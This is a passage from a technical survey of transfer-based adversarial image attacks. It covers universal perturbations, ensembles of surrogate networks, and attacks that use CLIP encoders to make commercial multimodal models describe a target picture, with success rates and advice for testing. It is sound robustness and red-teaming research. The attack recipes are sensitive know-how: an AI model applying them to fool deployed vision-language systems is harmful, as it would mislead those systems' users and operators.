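The low figures may be due as much to short runs as to a lack of images. Liu, Zhong and colleagues made 20 passes in batches of 250, with steps of 1/255. At those settings, 10,000 images give 800 updates and 500 images give 40, while a pixel needs ten steps in the same direction to reach the edge of the budget. Weng and colleagues made even fewer updates with 100 images (25, at their stated settings), but they used the Adam optimiser and rescaled the perturbation after each update so that its largest entry equalled the budget. Adam's first step moves nearly every pixel by the same amount,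 so rescaling puts nearly every pixel at the edge of the budget after one update.

Shafahi and colleagues made more passes over smaller image sets to avoid short runs. They made 100 passes over 500 images, 40 over 1,000 or 2,000, and ten over larger sets, so the set of 500 received as many gradient computations as a set of 5,000. The improvement they found beyond 1,000 images is therefore better evidence that having more images helps, apart from the extra computation, at least for Inception-v3 and sign steps.

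They also measured accuracy instead of the fooling rate, which counts every image whose predicted label changes, even from wrong to right. Their attacks lowered the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 78% to 20.1%. The fooling rate must then have been at least 57.9%, but it could have been as high as 100%, depending on what happened to the photographs that the network had already misclassified. Curves of accuracy and fooling rate therefore can't be compared point by point.

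The number of images needed also depends on other choices. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues trained a network to generate a perturbation that bends each image slightly as well as changing its pixel values. On GoogLeNet, 1,000 images with bending worked as well as 4,000 without it. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, also used a generator, on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-101 they attacked had an error rate of 6.25% on unaltered photographs. The attack raised this to 17.1% when they used 50 images to train the generator and to 80.2% when they used 10,000, which contradicts their statement that the number of images has no significant effect.

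An attacker can tell the two causes of failure apart by checking the fooling rate on the training images. If that rate is also low, the run was too short or the steps were too small. If it is high but the rate on new photographs is low, the perturbation has overfitted, and training on more images should help. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found almost no overfitting with 10,000 training images. Their GoogLeNet perturbation fooled 80.8% of the training images and 78.9% of new ones.

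Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues offer an explanation for why a perturbation computed from a few images also works on many others. They found that the directions in which images cross the decision boundary lie mostly in a small subspace. A random perturbation drawn from the 100 most important of these directions fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of photographs that they had not used to find the subspace, compared with 10% for a random perturbation of the same length from the whole space. A few hundred images may be enough to locate much of this subspace.

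The images need not come from the network's own training data either. Weng and colleagues replaced ImageNet photographs with ones from COCO, an object detection dataset. The average fooling rate on the three attacked networks fell only from 94.2% to 93.3% with cross-entropy, but from 88.3% to 77.5% with a loss based on the margin between logits. Their conclusion that the training data barely matters therefore does not hold for every loss.

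### Batch size and the cost of taking signs

The average gradient estimated from a small batch is noisy and often has the wrong sign at individual pixels, as does an average over few surrogates. Taking the gradient's sign also discards its magnitude. Liu, Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with two successive gradients whose values at two pixels are (−0.01, 0.70) and (1.00, −0.01). Their signs are (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), so the two steps cancel and leave both pixels unchanged. A step along the sum of the gradients, (0.99, 0.69), would raise both.

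Larger batches reduce both problems. In experiments by Liu, Zhong and colleagues, the fooling rate rose with batch size at first but fell when batches became very large. They compare the fall to model training, where large batches tend to lead to sharp optima that generalise poorly. Another possible cause is the smaller number of updates. In 20 passes over 10,000 images, a batch size of 250 allows 800 updates, while a batch size of 2,500 allows only 80.

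Their method, stochastic gradient aggregation, keeps the small batches but delays the sign. For VGG-16, each update works as follows:

1. Draw a large batch of 250 images and make a temporary copy of the perturbation.
2. Draw ten of the 250 images, compute their average gradient at the copy, and add it to a running sum.
3. Move the copy one signed step along that gradient, then repeat from step 2 until 100 small batches have contributed.
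4. Discard the copy and move the real perturbation one signed step along the sum.

The inner loop resembles SVRE's, except that SVRE draws surrogates instead of images. The copy follows a noisy path, which is meant to keep the attack away from sharp maxima. Summing the gradients preserves large ones that taking the sign repeatedly would cancel.

Each update uses 1,000 image gradients, four times as many as a PGD step on 250 images. To check whether the extra computation explained the gain, Liu, Zhong and colleagues ran the same inner loop but kept its updated copy of the perturbation instead of using the summed gradients. This did much worse, so summing the gradients helps. Of the inner batch sizes tested (two, five, ten and 20 images), ten worked best on VGG-16. Performance peaked when the inner loop used each image four times on average.

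Momentum also sums gradients before taking the sign, so one would expect it to overlap with aggregation. These are average fooling rates over all pairs of a surrogate and a tested network among the five, including each surrogate itself, with 10,000 training images:

| Attack | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch PGD | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Gradient aggregation | 68.6% | 70.3% |

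Aggregation adds about five points and momentum about two. Hayes and Danezis saw no significant effect of batch sizes from 16 to 128. This fits the lost-signs explanation, because they trained their generator without taking the sign of the gradient.

### Varying the network during the attack

All these attacks use a network with fixed weights. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, change the weights and the images at every step, so that the perturbation has to work against harder opponents:

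$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(\theta_i^*;\,x_i^*+\delta),\,y_i\big), \qquad (\theta_i^*,x_i^*)=\arg\min_{\|\theta'-\theta\|_2\le\rho,\;\|x'-x_i\|_2\le r}\ell\big(f(\theta';x'),y_i\big)$$

The inner minimisation searches for nearby weights and a nearby image that increase the network's confidence in the original label. Solving this separately for each image would require storing thousands of networks, so the attack shares one modified network across each mini-batch. Starting from the original weights, it takes ten gradient steps on the weights to lower the loss on the unperturbed batch, then ten steps on the images to lower the loss further. Finally, it updates δ with Adam to raise the loss, and discards the modified weights and images.

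The allowed distances ρ and r start small and grow with each pass, and the attack is much weaker without this gradual increase. Adjusting the weights first always worked better than leaving both weights and images unchanged. Alternating between the two worked worse than leaving them unchanged, probably because weights fitted to altered images no longer suit ordinary photographs.

On VGG-16, the full attack took 141 minutes, compared with 89 for gradient aggregation and 28 for mini-batch PGD. The attacker runs the attack only once, because the finished perturbation needs no further computation.

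### Whether more images help on other models

Zhang, Xu and colleagues made perturbations on each of the same five networks and tested them on all five, with 500 and with 10,000 images. They also ran AT-UAP, an attack from 2022 that changes the training images in a similar way but leaves the weights alone. Separating the surrogate from the other four networks gives these averages:

| Attack | Surrogate, 500 images | Surrogate, 10,000 images | Other networks, 500 images | Other networks, 10,000 images |
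|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch PGD | 60.4% | 91.7% | 32.2% | 56.1% |
| Gradient aggregation | 77.9% | 94.5% | 47.8% | 61.2% |
| AT-UAP | 86.6% | 94.7% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| Dynamic maximin | 92.3% | 95.9% | 59.4% | 64.3% |

Using 10,000 images instead of 500 improved transfer to other models by 5 to 24 points. The gain was smallest for the attack that already did well on its surrogate with 500 images, which suggests that much of the gain for the other attacks came from finishing the optimisation. At the stated settings, the larger set allowed 20 times as many updates. Dynamic maximin transferred better with 500 images than mini-batch PGD did with 10,000. Some of its advantage may come from Adam, which AT-UAP also uses and the first two attacks do not.

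The improvement has a ceiling. Both Liu, Zhong and colleagues and Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that the average fooling rate over the five networks stopped rising beyond a certain number of images. A simple model of the errors shows why. Suppose that a pixel's gradient consists of a part that works everywhere, an error specific to the image with variance A, an error specific to the model with variance B, and an error specific to the pair with variance C. If these errors are independent, averaging over n images and T models leaves a variance of

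$$\frac{A}{n}+\frac{B}{T}+\frac{C}{nT}$$

With one surrogate, all of B remains no matter how many images the attacker uses. Adding a second surrogate halves it, which should matter most when the attacker already has many images.

The same experiments allow a rough test of this. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also made perturbations on VGG-16 and AlexNet together, averaging their losses. These are the average fooling rates on three networks outside the pair (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152):

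| Attack | VGG-16, 500 images | Both, 500 images | VGG-16, 10,000 images | Both, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch PGD | 33.7% | 29.4% | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Gradient aggregation | 53.0% | 56.9% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| AT-UAP | 45.8% | 52.0% | 55.2% | 65.0% |
| Dynamic maximin | 60.9% | 60.5% | 67.1% | 69.7% |

With 10,000 images, adding AlexNet improved every attack by three to ten points. With 500 images, it helped two attacks and slightly hurt the others. In that run, mini-batch PGD fooled the two surrogates, AlexNet and VGG-16, only 52% and 58% of the time, so it had not yet succeeded even on the networks it was optimized against. Adding momentum raised the average fooling rate over the surrogates and four other networks from 37.2% to 54.3%, but with 10,000 images it added only 1.8 points.

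Going from 500 to 10,000 images therefore usually helped more than adding the second network. But AlexNet is old and a poor surrogate by itself, and a better second network might have changed the comparison. Hayes and Danezis trained their generator on three CIFAR-10 networks at once and found this no better than training on one, but they tested the generator only on those three, so the result is no evidence about unseen models.

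Once the attacker has a few thousand images, the choice of surrogate and loss can matter more than the number of images. In the 2016 experiments, which all used 10,000 images, perturbations made on VGG-19 fooled the other five networks 61% of the time on average, while those made on GoogLeNet fooled them 43% of the time. Weng and colleagues found a wider range among loss functions. Their perturbations made on ResNet-50 fooled four unseen networks 71.3% of the time when the loss made the logits of the original and altered images as dissimilar as possible, and 59.9% of the time with cross-entropy. A loss that amplified the network's internal activations fooled ResNet-50 itself 78.5% of the time but the unseen networks only 35.1% of the time.

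## Using image encoders as surrogates for multimodal language models

The targets so far have been classifiers. A multimodal large language model takes an image as input and produces text. Given the photograph of the anemone fish, it might output "an orange fish among the tentacles of a sea anemone". It has no list of class scores for a surrogate to reproduce, and many companies keep their models' weights private. Researchers who test these models with transfer attacks therefore often use open image encoders as surrogates. An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other networks to use.

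### Why an encoder can stand in for the whole model

The most common surrogates are versions of CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on captioned pictures from the web. Training gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so the embedding of the fish photograph is close to that of the words "a clownfish on a reef". This makes CLIP's image encoder convenient for supplying images to a language model. The open model LLaVA, for example, passes the encoder's output through a small projection layer to its language model. The language model never receives the pixels, so if the encoder's output for the fish resembles its output for a cat, the model is likely to describe a cat.

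Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that the damage enters mainly through the encoder. They attacked LLaVA as a whole, using the loss on its answers. The visual features that reached the language model before and after the attack had a cosine similarity of only 0.53. Adding random noise to the attacked images raised the similarity to 0.71 and restored much of LLaVA's performance, with no change to the language model.

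The argument is less certain for commercial models, whose encoders are usually secret. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 captioned photographs to measure how similarly two CLIP encoders and the encoders of two open multimodal models represent the same pictures. Similarity was highest in layers shortly before the last. One of the open models was a version of LLaVA, a family built on CLIP, so only the other, InternVL-3.5, provides much independent evidence. For closed models, the main evidence is whether the attacks transfer.

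### Similarity instead of a loss on labels

The attacker chooses a target image, such as a photograph of a cat, and changes the fish photograph until the encoders give the two similar embeddings. With f_t(x) for the embedding that encoder t gives to image x, the attack maximises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos\big(f_t(x+\delta),\,f_t(x_{\text{tar}})\big)\qquad\text{with } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

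Each encoder has its own embedding space, often with a different number of dimensions. The attack therefore computes the similarity between the two images within each encoder, then averages these similarities. Averaging the embeddings themselves, as one averages logits, would be meaningless. Projection, momentum and averaging over altered copies work as before.

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so no encoder can raise the average without limit, whereas cross-entropy can grow without limit in an untargeted attack. The gradient of the cosine with respect to f_t has length sin θ/‖f_t‖, where θ is the angle between the two embeddings, so it also shrinks as they align. For embeddings of equal length, an encoder with a similarity of 0.9 has a gradient less than half as long as one with a similarity of 0.2 (sin θ is 0.44 against 0.98). The average therefore tends to give more weight to encoders that the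 image has not yet fooled, although backpropagation through each network can change the gradient's length.

These attacks aim to change how a model describes an image. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) found that images meant to undo a model's safety training transferred poorly to other models, even when optimized against an ensemble.

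### Twelve encoders and nine multimodal models

In their scaling study, Liu and colleagues first tested images made on up to 64 ordinary classifiers. Success on three open multimodal models rose with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, as it had on classifiers, but the multimodal models were harder to fool. They then switched to 12 CLIP-style encoders and nine multimodal models, six of them commercial. The success rates below count an answer as a success if it mentions the target:

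| Target | GPT-4o at 8/255 | GPT-4o at 16/255 | Nine models at 8/255 | Nine models at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 99% | 56% | 94% |
| Bird | 56% | 97% | 50% | 91% |
| Ship | 57% | 91% | 51% | 87% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% | 40% | 85% |
| Car | 22% | 52% | 21% | 51% |

Doubling the perturbation budget raised the nine-model average by 30 to 45 points, depending on the target. The target mattered more than the model. At 16/255, success for "car" ranged from 42% to 55% across the nine models, while GPT-4o's rates ranged from 52% to 99% across the five targets. The paper's headline figure of over 90% on GPT-4o holds for three of the five targets, and the average over all five is 86%. The attack's target is a picture rather than a word, so an unsuitable picture of a car could explain some of the difference.

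The trend with the number of surrogates continued for the CLIP encoders, but 12 encoders give only a small range for testing a logarithmic law. The encoders are also closely related. Eleven are vision transformers, and seven were trained on the same collection of captioned images, LAION-2B.

### Attacks on newer models

Newer versions have since replaced all nine models, and some are considerably harder to fool. M-Attack, published in 2025, passed 90% on GPT-4o with three CLIP encoders. At each step it takes a random crop of the altered photograph and a random crop of the target image, and makes their embeddings more similar. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, introduced its successor, M-Attack-V2, in February 2026 and later revised the paper to cover newer models. In their tests at 16/255, M-Attack succeeded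 98% of the time on GPT-5 but only 40% on GPT-6 Astra. (A different language model judged the answers in the two tests, which may account for some of the drop.)

Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack's gradients from successive steps were almost at right angles. Even with the target crop held fixed, two crops of the photograph gave gradients with a similarity below 0.1 once the crops' shared area fell below 80% of their combined area. This is partly because vision transformers cut an image into a fixed grid of square patches, so shifting a crop by a few pixels changes which pixels share a patch. The gradients of a ResNet-50, which has no such grid, were much more stable.

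M-Attack-V2 averages gradients over ten crops per step. It also uses a fourth encoder and two more target images similar to the first. Success rose from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The perturbation budget also affects success on these models. In a separate test, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-6 Astra 13% of the time at 4/255, 44% at 8/255 and 68% at 16/255. On Grok 4.7, it succeeded 57% of the time at 4/255. People can sometimes see the changes made at the largest budget. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to look for altered images, participants identified 42% of those made at 16/255 and 27% of those made at 8/255, while wrongly flagging 2% and 7% of the unaltered images, respectively.

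### More crops or more encoders

Zhao and colleagues derive the same variance formula for K crops as for other altered copies of one image. It includes a part that averaging cannot remove, which they interpret as a useful direction shared by the crops. But the formula measures errors after subtracting that direction, and those errors are uncorrelated when the crops are drawn independently. Like other altered copies, extra crops cannot average out what is peculiar to one encoder, but adding other encoders can.

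Their measurements agree with this. Increasing the number of crops from five to 40 raised the success rate from 62% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol, but required eight times as many gradients. Adding two other kinds of surrogate to the four CLIP encoders raised the rate from 60% to 73% on Astra and from 61% to 75% on Sol. These were DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, and InternVL3-1B, a small multimodal model.

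The attack by Nie and colleagues, O-Attack, allows a closer comparison. They varied the number of encoders and the number of crops separately, at 16/255, and averaged success over six commercial models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The third column multiplies the first two:

| Encoders | Crops per step | Gradients per step | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 71.7% |
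| 1 | 10 | 10 | 60.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 75.2% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 70.3% and 74.9% (two pairs) |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 77.3% |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 81.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 82.2% |

Three encoders with three crops each beat one encoder with ten crops by almost 12 points, while using one fewer gradient per step. Three encoders with five crops each also did slightly better than either pair of encoders with ten crops each. The comparison is rough because a gradient takes more compute through a large encoder than through a small one, but it suggests that an attacker with a limited number of gradients should use a second and third encoder before adding many crops.

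The fourth encoder added only 0.8 points. It has the same architecture as one of the first three but different training data, so it may have contributed few new errors to average over. The jump from eight crops to ten probably overstates the benefit of the extra crops. The rates for three, five and eight crops on individual models are all whole percentages, which suggests a test on 100 images, while the rates for ten crops match the main experiment on 1,000.

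How an attack uses its encoders can matter more than how many it has. With the same three encoders and on the same six models, M-Attack averaged 39.7% and FOA-Attack 46.2%. M-Attack-V2 reached 69.2% with four encoders, and MPCAttack reached 69.7% with five or six surrogates (the paper gives both counts). O-Attack matches embeddings from several late layers instead of just the last, uses captions of both images, and penalises differences in similarity across encoders and crops. It also switches off random parts of each encoder at every step, much as ghost networks do for classifiers. Without this random variation, its average fell from 81.4% to 71.2%, about as much as when an encoder was removed.

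The choice of encoders matters as well. Zhao and colleagues compared pairs of encoders with the same patch size on models that were current in 2025:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Four CLIP encoders, all three patch sizes | 99% | 67% | 97% |

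Claude 3.7 would have seemed almost immune if tested only with the first pair. The mixed set came close to the best pair or beat it on every model, so mixing patch sizes is a sensible precaution when the target's encoder is unknown.

### Judging success from text

A model's description of an image has to be interpreted to decide whether an attack succeeded, whereas a classifier's label can simply be marked right or wrong. Researchers usually have another language model judge the description, but the rules they give it differ. Liu and colleagues used two rules. The stricter one requires the description to state that the target is present and not to mention noise, poor quality or modification. The looser one, used for the table of cats and cars, only requires a mention of the target. Success rates were about ten points higher under the looser rule at 8/255, but a description of "a fish with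 a pattern like cat fur" could also count as a success. The table gives no rates for unaltered photographs, some of which may already show a bird or a car.

In the 2026 papers, the model under test describes both the altered photograph and the target image, and a judge scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successes, while Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3, so their success rates are not comparable, even for the same attack.

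Zhao and colleagues also counted how many human-chosen keywords for the target image appeared in the model's description. For M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra, the success rate was 60% by the judge's scores. The keyword success rate was 69% when a quarter of the keywords had to match, 50% when half did and 20% when all did. Some matches occur by chance, since an older attack with a success rate of 3% or less by the judge's scores still matched a quarter of the keywords about 14% of the time.

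Small differences between attacks are unreliable in these tests, because most of the results come from only 100 pairs of images and the models' answers vary from run to run. At the same budget, M-Attack-V2's rate on GPT-6 Luna was 76% in the main comparison and 58% in the test of different budgets. On 1,000 pairs it was 61%, still well above M-Attack's 32%.

### When the target has a robust encoder

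Results can change greatly if the model under test has an encoder trained on adversarial examples. Malik and colleagues built versions of LLaVA with different encoders and attacked each with full access to its gradients. They measured captions by CIDEr, a score for agreement with human-written captions, and answers to questions by accuracy. These are averages under their strongest attack, at 8/255:

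| Encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Answers, no attack | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| Robust, trained on ImageNet labels only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Robust, trained on web images with captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

The robust encoder trained with captions preserved much of the model's performance under attack and reduced performance on unaltered images only slightly. With the encoder trained only on ImageNet labels, the captioning score fell by almost half even on unaltered images. Adversarial training of the rest of the model did not make up for a non-robust encoder. With ordinary CLIP, this training lowered the captioning score on unaltered images to 54.8, and the score under attack remained zero.

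These white-box attacks give a reason to expect that images made on ordinary CLIP encoders would transfer less well to a model with a robust encoder, though they don't measure that transfer. The most robust version combined the caption-trained encoder with adversarial training of the rest of the model. Its visual features for attacked and original images had a similarity of about 0.95, compared with 0.53 for ordinary CLIP.

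## Testing a model or a defence by transfer

The result of a transfer test depends on the rules of the test as well as on the attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran OPS, the strongest attack in the 2026 benchmark, from a standard ResNet-50 against three other standard networks. On average it succeeded 71.9% of the time at a budget of 16/255 and 14.3% of the time at 4/255. A tester can avoid most of the known mistakes by working in this order:

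1. Fix the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows.
2. Choose images that the target model classifies correctly.
3. Keep the target and its close relatives out of the ensemble.
4. Run plain attacks as baselines, with the same amount of computation.
5. Choose the number of steps and other settings on models that play no part in the final test.
6. Report the success rate on each target separately, with its margin of error.

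### The budget and what the attacker knows

Most transfer studies use a perturbation budget of 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that such large changes can damage the image, so that models fail without sharing a weakness, and their main test uses 4/255. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) also uses 4/255, the budget of the RobustBench leaderboard for ImageNet.

Damage to the image alone is unlikely to explain most of the success at 16/255, because plain PGD from the same ResNet-50, at the same budget, fooled the other three networks only 6.2% of the time. But some patterns of change may be more destructive than others, so a tester who uses a large budget should also try random noise of the same size to measure how often the networks make errors without the surrogate's gradients.

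The result of a transfer test also depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and classified them by four assumptions: whether the attacker can query the target, how much detail the replies contain, how closely the attacker's data match the target's training data, and how much data the attacker has. Most transfer attacks assume surrogates trained on the same data as the target or very similar data. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for an attacker with plenty of loosely related data, which they consider the most realistic case. A test between two ImageNet classifiers is therefore weak evidence about how well attacks transfer to a private model with private training data.

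Comparisons are also unfair when one attack has more knowledge than another. ODS-RGF, an attack that combines queries with surrogates, needed 1,242 queries per image on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first tried to fool the target by transfer, then ran Square Attack on the images where transfer failed. This combination needed 117 queries.

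### Images, preprocessing and files

An image that the target already misclassifies can't show whether an attack works. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces TA-Bench, a benchmark built on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all ten of its target models classify correctly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues apply the same rule to 500 photographs.

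Photographs that ten networks all classify correctly are probably easier to classify than average and harder to turn into errors, and under this rule the set has to change whenever someone adds a weaker model. Filtering separately for each target avoids this, but then the targets are not tested on the same photographs. Either way, the report should give each model's error rate on the unaltered images.

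The target should also receive images as it would in use. Many classifiers resize a photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and crop the middle 224 by 224 before classifying it. The attacker doesn't know the preprocessing, so the attack can't allow for it, but many studies skip this step. When Li, Guo and colleagues restored each target's own preprocessing, the targets' average accuracy on I-FGSM examples made with a ResNet-50 rose from 86.16% to 87.79%.

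Wang and colleagues, who ran the 2026 benchmark, point out that several studies test floating-point images that no ordinary image file can hold. They recommend saving the adversarial examples as PNG or JPG files before testing. PNG is safer because it stores 8-bit pixel values exactly, whereas JPG compression changes them, which can remove part of the perturbation or push it over the budget. They also warn that newer ResNet weights in the torchvision library are more robust than older ones, so "ResNet-50" alone doesn't identify a model.

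### Surrogates related to the target

TransferBench, a benchmark presented at NeurIPS 2025, criticises earlier tests of ensemble attacks for using surrogates too similar to the target. Surrogates can resemble the target in architecture, training data or training method.

A transfer test can easily include a surrogate closely related to the target, as one in RobustBlack did. The test used BASES, an attack that adjusts how much weight it gives each surrogate according to the target's responses. Against a robust Swin-L transformer, the attack succeeded 1.26% of the time with standard surrogates and 12.55% with robust ones. However, one of the robust surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller transformer from the same research team with the same kind of adversarial training. Part of the gain may therefore come from Swin-B's similarity to the target rather than from the surrogates' robustness. Running such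 an attack with and without the related surrogate would separate the two effects.

A target can also contain a model similar to the attacker's surrogate. Djilani and colleagues tested a defence that mixes the outputs of a robust network and a standard one. It ranked second among their nine defences against AutoAttack, but did worse than older networks with plain adversarial training against several transfer attacks, including MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM. They suspect that the standard network shares weaknesses with the standard surrogates that most attackers use.

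### Baselines at equal cost

Many new attacks look good only because their developers compared them with weak ones. In the 2026 benchmark, VMI-FGSM, published in 2021, averages 52.7% over the 13 models. Several later gradient-based attacks do worse, including AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%), DTA (41.2%) and GNP (43.6%). Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons have been unfair.

Their own comparison isn't quite fair either, because VMI-FGSM computes 21 gradients per step and some of the attacks compared with it compute far fewer. IE-FGSM, for instance, averages two gradients per step and reaches 43.1%. DIM, a method from 2018 that computes one gradient per step, is a better baseline for attacks that compute few gradients. Its average is 49.6%, higher than that of any of these four, so they would have looked unimpressive beside it.

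Li, Guo and colleagues looked for a stronger baseline by testing combinations of simple methods on all ten surrogates, with a budget of 8/255, 100 steps and only one altered copy of the image per step. The best combination added uniform noise, dropped random patches of the perturbation, resized and shifted the image, and used a form of momentum that looks ahead along the previous gradient. It lowered the targets' average accuracy to 42.42%. Replacing its momentum with Nesterov's version or the ordinary one gave 42.45% and 42.46%, so the type of momentum hardly mattered once the image was changing at every step. Adding more methods didn't always help. Accuracy rose to 43.12% when they added random scaling, and to 44.11% when they also mixed in other images.

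Attacks that run for the same number of steps can take different amounts of time. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201, first for 100 steps each and then for 30 minutes per batch. MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with DIM's resizing, did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM at equal steps, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better at equal time. In a longer run, its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%, and that run still took less time than 40 steps of Admix, the attack that mixes in other images. Run time depends on the hardware, so careful researchers also report the number of gradients.

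### Choosing the settings without the target

Suya and colleagues recommend running each attack until its success rate stops rising. However, the attacker can't see the success rate on the target or reliably infer it from the surrogates. In their targeted attacks, success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target kept growing. Relying on the surrogates' loss can instead lead the attacker to run the attack too long. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, untargeted success peaked after about ten steps, but the loss on the surrogates kept rising until the end of the run.

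A set of development models, which are neither surrogates nor final targets, solves this problem. The tester uses them to choose the number of steps, the decay factor and the number of copies, then runs the attack once on the targets. If the targets include robust models, the development set should too.

Tuning on the target gives the attacker feedback that a pure transfer attack doesn't have. It also inflates the measured success rate, because the best score is partly due to luck. If 20 settings all have a true success rate of 40%, and the tester tries each on a separate sample of 1,000 images, the best will score about 43% on average. Using the same images for all 20 reduces this effect because their scores are then correlated.

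### Sampling error

For a success rate p measured on n images, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 40%, this is about 3 percentage points on 1,000 images and 10 on 100. The studies in this section differ in their margins as well as their rules:

| Study | Main budget | Images | What counts as success | Margin at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Guo and colleagues (TA-Bench) | 8/255 | 5,000 | An error on an image that every target classified correctly | 1.4 points |
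| Wang and colleagues (the 2026 benchmark) | 16/255 | 1,000 | Any error | 3.0 points |
| Djilani and colleagues (RobustBlack) | 4/255 | 5,000 | Any change in the predicted label | 1.4 points |
| Wang, Zheng and colleagues | 4/255 | 500 | An error on an image that every model classified correctly | 4.3 points |

The formula is unreliable when the measured success rate is near zero. If an attack fails on all 500 images, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

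Testing two attacks on the same images allows a more precise comparison than their separate margins suggest, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose one attack fools 43% of 1,000 images and another fools 40%. If the first alone fools 50 images and the second alone fools 20, the difference of 3 points has a margin of about 1.6 points, and the first attack is probably better. If those counts are instead 200 and 170, the margin is about 3.8 points, and the difference could be chance. Few papers publish these counts, though anyone who has saved the predictions can compute them.

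An image that is easy to attack on one model tends to be easy on others, so testing 1,000 images on 12 targets doesn't give 12,000 independent trials. The margin of error also accounts only for the choice of images, so it doesn't show how well the attack would work on a thirteenth model. OPS at 4/255, for example, averaged 14.3% over three networks, but the rates were 21.8% on a ConvNeXt-B, 13.0% on a Swin-B and 8.2% on a ViT-B.

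### The model that is wrong 40% of the time

The adversarially trained model in the 2026 benchmark misclassifies about 40% of the images from each of many attacks, although the success rates of these attacks differ greatly on other models. Because the rate is nearly the same across attacks, it looks more like the model's ordinary error than attack success, but Wang and colleagues don't give the model's error rate on unaltered photographs.

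Targeted attacks help check this explanation, because an ordinary mistake seldom lands on the label the attacker chose and so hardly affects the targeted success rate. Almost every targeted attack in the benchmark succeeds between 0.0% and 0.3% of the time on this model. The exception is OPS at 45.2%, which is odd because the same attack reaches only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. The low rates fit the explanation, but they don't prove that untargeted attacks fail, since targeted attacks are harder.

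A rough correction is possible. Let r be the published rate and b the error rate without an attack, and assume that images the model already got wrong stay wrong. The attack's success on the remaining images is then

$$s = \frac{r-b}{1-b}$$

Taking I-FGSM's 39.7% as the value of b gives these estimates:

| Attack | Published rate | Estimated success on correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 1.5% |
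| VMI-FGSM | 41.9% | 3.6% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 13.1% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 35.2% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 51.6% |

I-FGSM may have caused a few of the errors itself, which would make b lower and the estimates too low. The lowest rate of any untargeted attack on this model is 38.4%. With that as b, the success rate would be 3.6% for MI-FGSM and 36.5% for OPS. So for most attacks the 40% is nearly all ordinary error, but a few attacks do transfer to this model. DRA, which has the highest rate, first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of the training images. This suggests that the choice of surrogate matters a great deal against a robust target.

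### Low transfer is not robustness

Adversarial training stops most transfer from standard surrogates. In the tests by Djilani and colleagues, the success rate of LGV, which makes many surrogates from one network, fell from 87.39% on a standard target to 2.17% on an adversarially trained one. But a model that resists transfer can still be easy to fool for someone with its gradients, or even for someone who can only query it:

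| Adversarially trained target | MI-FGSM (transfer) | LGV (transfer) | Square Attack (queries) | AutoAttack (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.3% | 2.3% | 20.6% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.7% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 43.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 15.1% | 42.9% |
| Swin-L | 0.6% | 1.0% | 8.7% | 26.0% |

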